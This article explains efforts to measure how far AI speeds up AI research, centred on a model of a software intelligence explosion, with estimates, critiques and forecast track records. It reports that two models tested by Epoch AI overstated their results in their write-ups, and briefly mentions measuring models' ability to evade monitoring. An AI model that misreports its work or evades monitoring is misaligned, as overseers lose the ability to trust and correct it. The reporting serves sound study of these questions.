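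Anthropic instead proposes combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies. The proposal builds on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute between uses.

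A capability index detects gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, but companies can train for the benchmarks behind it, and those benchmarks can saturate. Anthropic's index, which adapts Epoch AI's method to hundreds of benchmarks, is also hard for outsiders to check because most of those benchmarks are internal. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by an outside writer, warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor the main measures.

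## Efficiency and capability in a model of automated AI research

AI companies want to measure how much AI speeds up AI research because the effect could compound, with each model helping to build a better one sooner. In October 2026 Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, asked whether this could happen through software alone, with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Researchers call self-sustaining acceleration under those conditions a software intelligence explosion.

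Earlier models added up all research effort in one unit, so enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The new model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, its output per unit of compute on those tasks. Compute here means the computing power a company uses to run finished models as automated researchers.

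### Why neither can replace the other

In the model, research tasks are complements, so ten times as much coding does little good if nobody has time to decide what to test. The size of the benefit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the scarcest kind of work limits all research. At σ = 1 or more, enough of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

Take an invented laboratory with 100 researchers. Its AI labour, X, is its compute multiplied by efficiency, counted in researcher-equivalents. If AI can do a share *a* of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the model's formula for research output reduces to

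output = 1 / [a²/X + (1 − a)²/100]

Without AI, output is 100. The formula holds until *a* reaches X / (X + 100), after which output stays at X + 100.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 396 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 400 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 100,100 |

When AI can do half the tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises output by only 1%, because 100 people still have to do the other half. Increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 99% to 99.9% adds nothing by itself, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. Together, the two improvements raise output from 10,100 to 100,100.

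### The two conditions

Improvements also get harder to find as AI advances. The model expresses this as

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here R is research output, A is the level of AI technology and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. A 1% rise in A makes AI η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating only if

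λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Nobody can measure these exponents separately, because A has no natural unit. But suppose technology grew at a steady rate g while research input grew at g_R. The extra input must then have just offset the extra difficulty, so λ × g_R = β × g. Efficiency grew at η × g over the same period, and dividing that by g_R gives λη/β, which has to exceed 1. The same reasoning turns the capability condition into a ratio of growth rates:

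efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / [(1 − σ) × g_R] = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 0.92 means a factor of 2.5 a year.

| Input | Value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Four estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Growth of research input, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
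| Growth of the time horizon, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's doubling time of 131 days |
| Software's share of that growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Growth of algorithms and training compute |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Human times on METR's tasks |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Epoch AI's economic model of automation |

Each doubling of accumulated research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round. It also raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research output by a factor of about 11, far more than needed.

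To estimate how fast efficiency grows, Tadepalli gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that the inference compute needed to reach a fixed test score falls about threefold a year, or 1.17 in logarithmic units. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for improvements that help training runs of every size equally.

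The figure for research input comes from staff numbers since late 2022, which have grown about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. That rate is far outside the range in the table, and using it would raise the efficiency returns to 4.4. Staff growth at leading companies is a reasonable choice for a model of what happens inside one of them, but the inference estimate comes from open-weight models, many of which other companies built.

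The model attributes only part of the increase in time horizons to software, because it holds hardware fixed and developers were also using about 4.5 times as much training compute each year. In natural-log units, algorithms improved by 1.27 a year and compute grew by 1.50, so software's share is 1.27 / 2.77, or 46%. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, which makes the algorithms' share 45% on the same log scale. The two calculations draw on some of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

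### From hours to a share of research

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizon. The inference treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard: a model with a four-hour horizon does every task shorter than four hours and none that are longer. It weights each task by the hours it takes people. Finally, it assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a power law, called a Pareto tail:

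share of work in tasks longer than T = constant × T^(−k)

With k = 1.31, doubling the time horizon T reduces the share of work left for people to 2^(−1.31), or 40%, of its previous value. Each doubling therefore automates 60% of the remaining work.

The evidence for k is thin. It comes from 96 tasks that METR timed people on. Only 15 took longer than four hours, where the fitted tail begins, and the longest took 18.5 hours. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, which is already beyond the range of the data behind the formula. Starting the tail at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52, and each doubling then automates only 30% of the remaining work.

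METR also chose these tasks for testing models, and they aren't a sample of AI researchers' daily work. Anthropic has better data. It sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but it published only the totals. With the individual ratings, a researcher could measure the automated share directly, without the power law.

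### Why 49% is not a probability

To see how uncertainty in the inputs affects the answer, Tadepalli drew each input at random from its range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in 7%. The efficiency returns were lower than the capability returns in 80% of the draws.

Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from combinations of inputs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

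The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that a researcher chose to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. A different reasonable choice of distributions would change it without any new evidence about AI. Using only the inference estimate would make the efficiency returns 1.17 / 0.86 = 1.36, and using only the three training estimates would make them 0.78. With the same spread, the efficiency condition would hold in about 76% of draws in the first case and 28% in the second, compared with 56% in the paper.

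The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck is more robust, because it depends on which return is lower, not on whether either exceeds 1. METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, from Kinniment and colleagues, raises the capability returns to about 4.1, which strengthens the finding.

Tadepalli concludes from this that a government that wants to slow AI progress should consider limiting efficiency before capability. In the model, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% from the central estimate is enough to prevent an explosion. If the returns are at the top of the 95% interval, 2.52, the cut would have to be 60%, so a regulator would first need much better measurements.

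Published estimates of the returns to software research are mostly based on training efficiency, and they also vary widely. The estimate is 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, start from AI that already does all AI research. They guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years. The new model can't test those guesses, because in it people always do some of the work.

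### Where the model could fail

The capability condition still holds even if a single input is quite far off. Returns are about 1.4 if either k is 0.52 or σ is 0. If both are true, returns fall to about 0.5 and human-only tasks would eventually stop the acceleration.

The assumption of a single scale of difficulty is more doubtful. METR's own tests include short tasks that AI does badly, such as scoring philosophical arguments, so length can't be the only obstacle. If 5% of research hours went to work that AI could never do, the model would rule out an explosion, because the human-only share would stop shrinking. But with σ at 0.61, research output could still rise to a ceiling of about 2,000 times what the staff could produce alone, compared with 20 times if σ were 0. A company or a government would care far more about that difference than about whether growth accelerates forever.

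The opposite conclusion has a similar weakness, because if both conditions hold, technology in the model becomes infinite in a finite time, which can't happen. Genewein and colleagues expect such growth to slow into an S-curve when it meets some limit, and they say nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

A more serious omission is the compute that researchers use for experiments. Automated researchers can propose many new training methods, but testing them requires chips, and the number of chips is fixed. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace this compute, and their two ways of measuring it gave opposite results. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour could replace compute easily. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, it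 was about zero. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support the lower estimate, because the most important algorithms show their full value only in large training runs. More efficient algorithms would let a company run more experiments on the same chips, but perhaps not enough of them at full scale.

The steady-growth assumption may bias the result the other way, because the ratio of growth rates understates the returns if progress was already accelerating during the period Tadepalli's data cover. Several measures of capability suggest that it was. The growth rates also come from different years, as Tadepalli acknowledges.

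### Is better work a gain in efficiency or in capability?

Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency when a model writes better code at the same cost. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), count both this and learning to do new tasks as gains in capability. For them, efficiency improves only when a model reaches the same level of capability with less compute.

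The boundary between efficiency and capability matters little in a model that adds all software progress together, but a great deal in one that sets a separate condition for each, because the efficiency condition holds only by a narrow margin. If 0.2 of the 0.92 in efficiency growth came from better work, Eth and Davidson's definitions would count it as capability, where the condition already holds by a wider margin. The efficiency returns would fall to 0.72 / 0.86 = 0.84, and the conclusion would change from explosion to no explosion even though the AI systems were the same.

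The error could also run in the opposite direction. Tadepalli's definition includes better work, but the main measurement is the falling cost of reaching a fixed test score, which captures better work only if an older model could have done equally well for more money. Gundlach and colleagues report that prices fell 1.7-fold a year for the lowest scores and 31-fold for the highest. Dividing these rates by the growth of research staff would give returns of 0.6 and 4.0, before allowing for cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins.

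Tadepalli concedes that the model leaves out AI with better judgment than any person about which research to pursue, which other forecasters consider an important route to an explosion. The model treats such judgment as cheap labour on a single task. If good judgment reduced the number of experiments a company needs, it would also ease the shortage of compute for experiments.

### What AI companies have observed

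Google DeepMind's statements in late 2026 seem to conflict. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, lab head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

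Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI can do a large share of the work and still only keep progress at its old pace. In the model, this happens when the lower of the two returns is exactly 1. The October finding is the better evidence on speed because it comes from a technical assessment of that question, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining the company's recent success in an interview.

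The 88% is also a check on the power law, which, taken literally, implies that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do about 94% of research hours. Part of the gap arises because the horizon requires success only half the time, and part may arise because people steer work that AI could have finished alone. The rest of the gap suggests that horizons on METR's tasks overstate what AI can do in ordinary research, as Naam argues from the companies' internal data. If real horizons were shorter by a constant factor, the capability returns would not change, because they depend only on how fast horizons grow. If real horizons also grow more slowly, the returns fall, but with the other inputs unchanged they stay above 1 as long as the horizon doubles at least once every 15 months.

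Anthropic's experience suggests a real acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR attributes most of the recent doubling in the company's rate of progress to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to read it. AI companies have also been adding chips and staff, so Anthropic's faster pace doesn't show that software alone could sustain the acceleration.

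Epoch AI tested a harder part of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, trying to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

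One task can't settle how much of AI research can be automated, but it shows that the distinction between capability and efficiency is hard to apply. If 15% of the gain counts as doing the task badly, cheaper compute might help by paying for more attempts. But if it counts as failing, the task belongs to the share of research that only humans can do, and no amount of AI labour can compensate for that.

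### Which quantities forecasters underestimated

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Some came from superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
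| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
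| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Forecasters were furthest off about what the best models could do in mathematics and programming. The FrontierMath forecast was more than three years late, and the one about open problems was almost three decades late. The revenue forecast was about five months late. People were right that the wider economy would change little at first.

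Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that progress would slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, and he misread percentages. Going from 2% to 4% on a hard test takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can be a sign of a large one to come soon. Both were mistakes in extending a trend in capability, and his forecasts improved once he corrected them.

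Some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. Todd's median forecast was $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which he now thinks may be too high.

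These forecasts are mostly about abilities, use and money, so they are little help in judging how well anyone can predict the compute needed for a fixed result. Tadepalli's answer depends most on that amount of compute.
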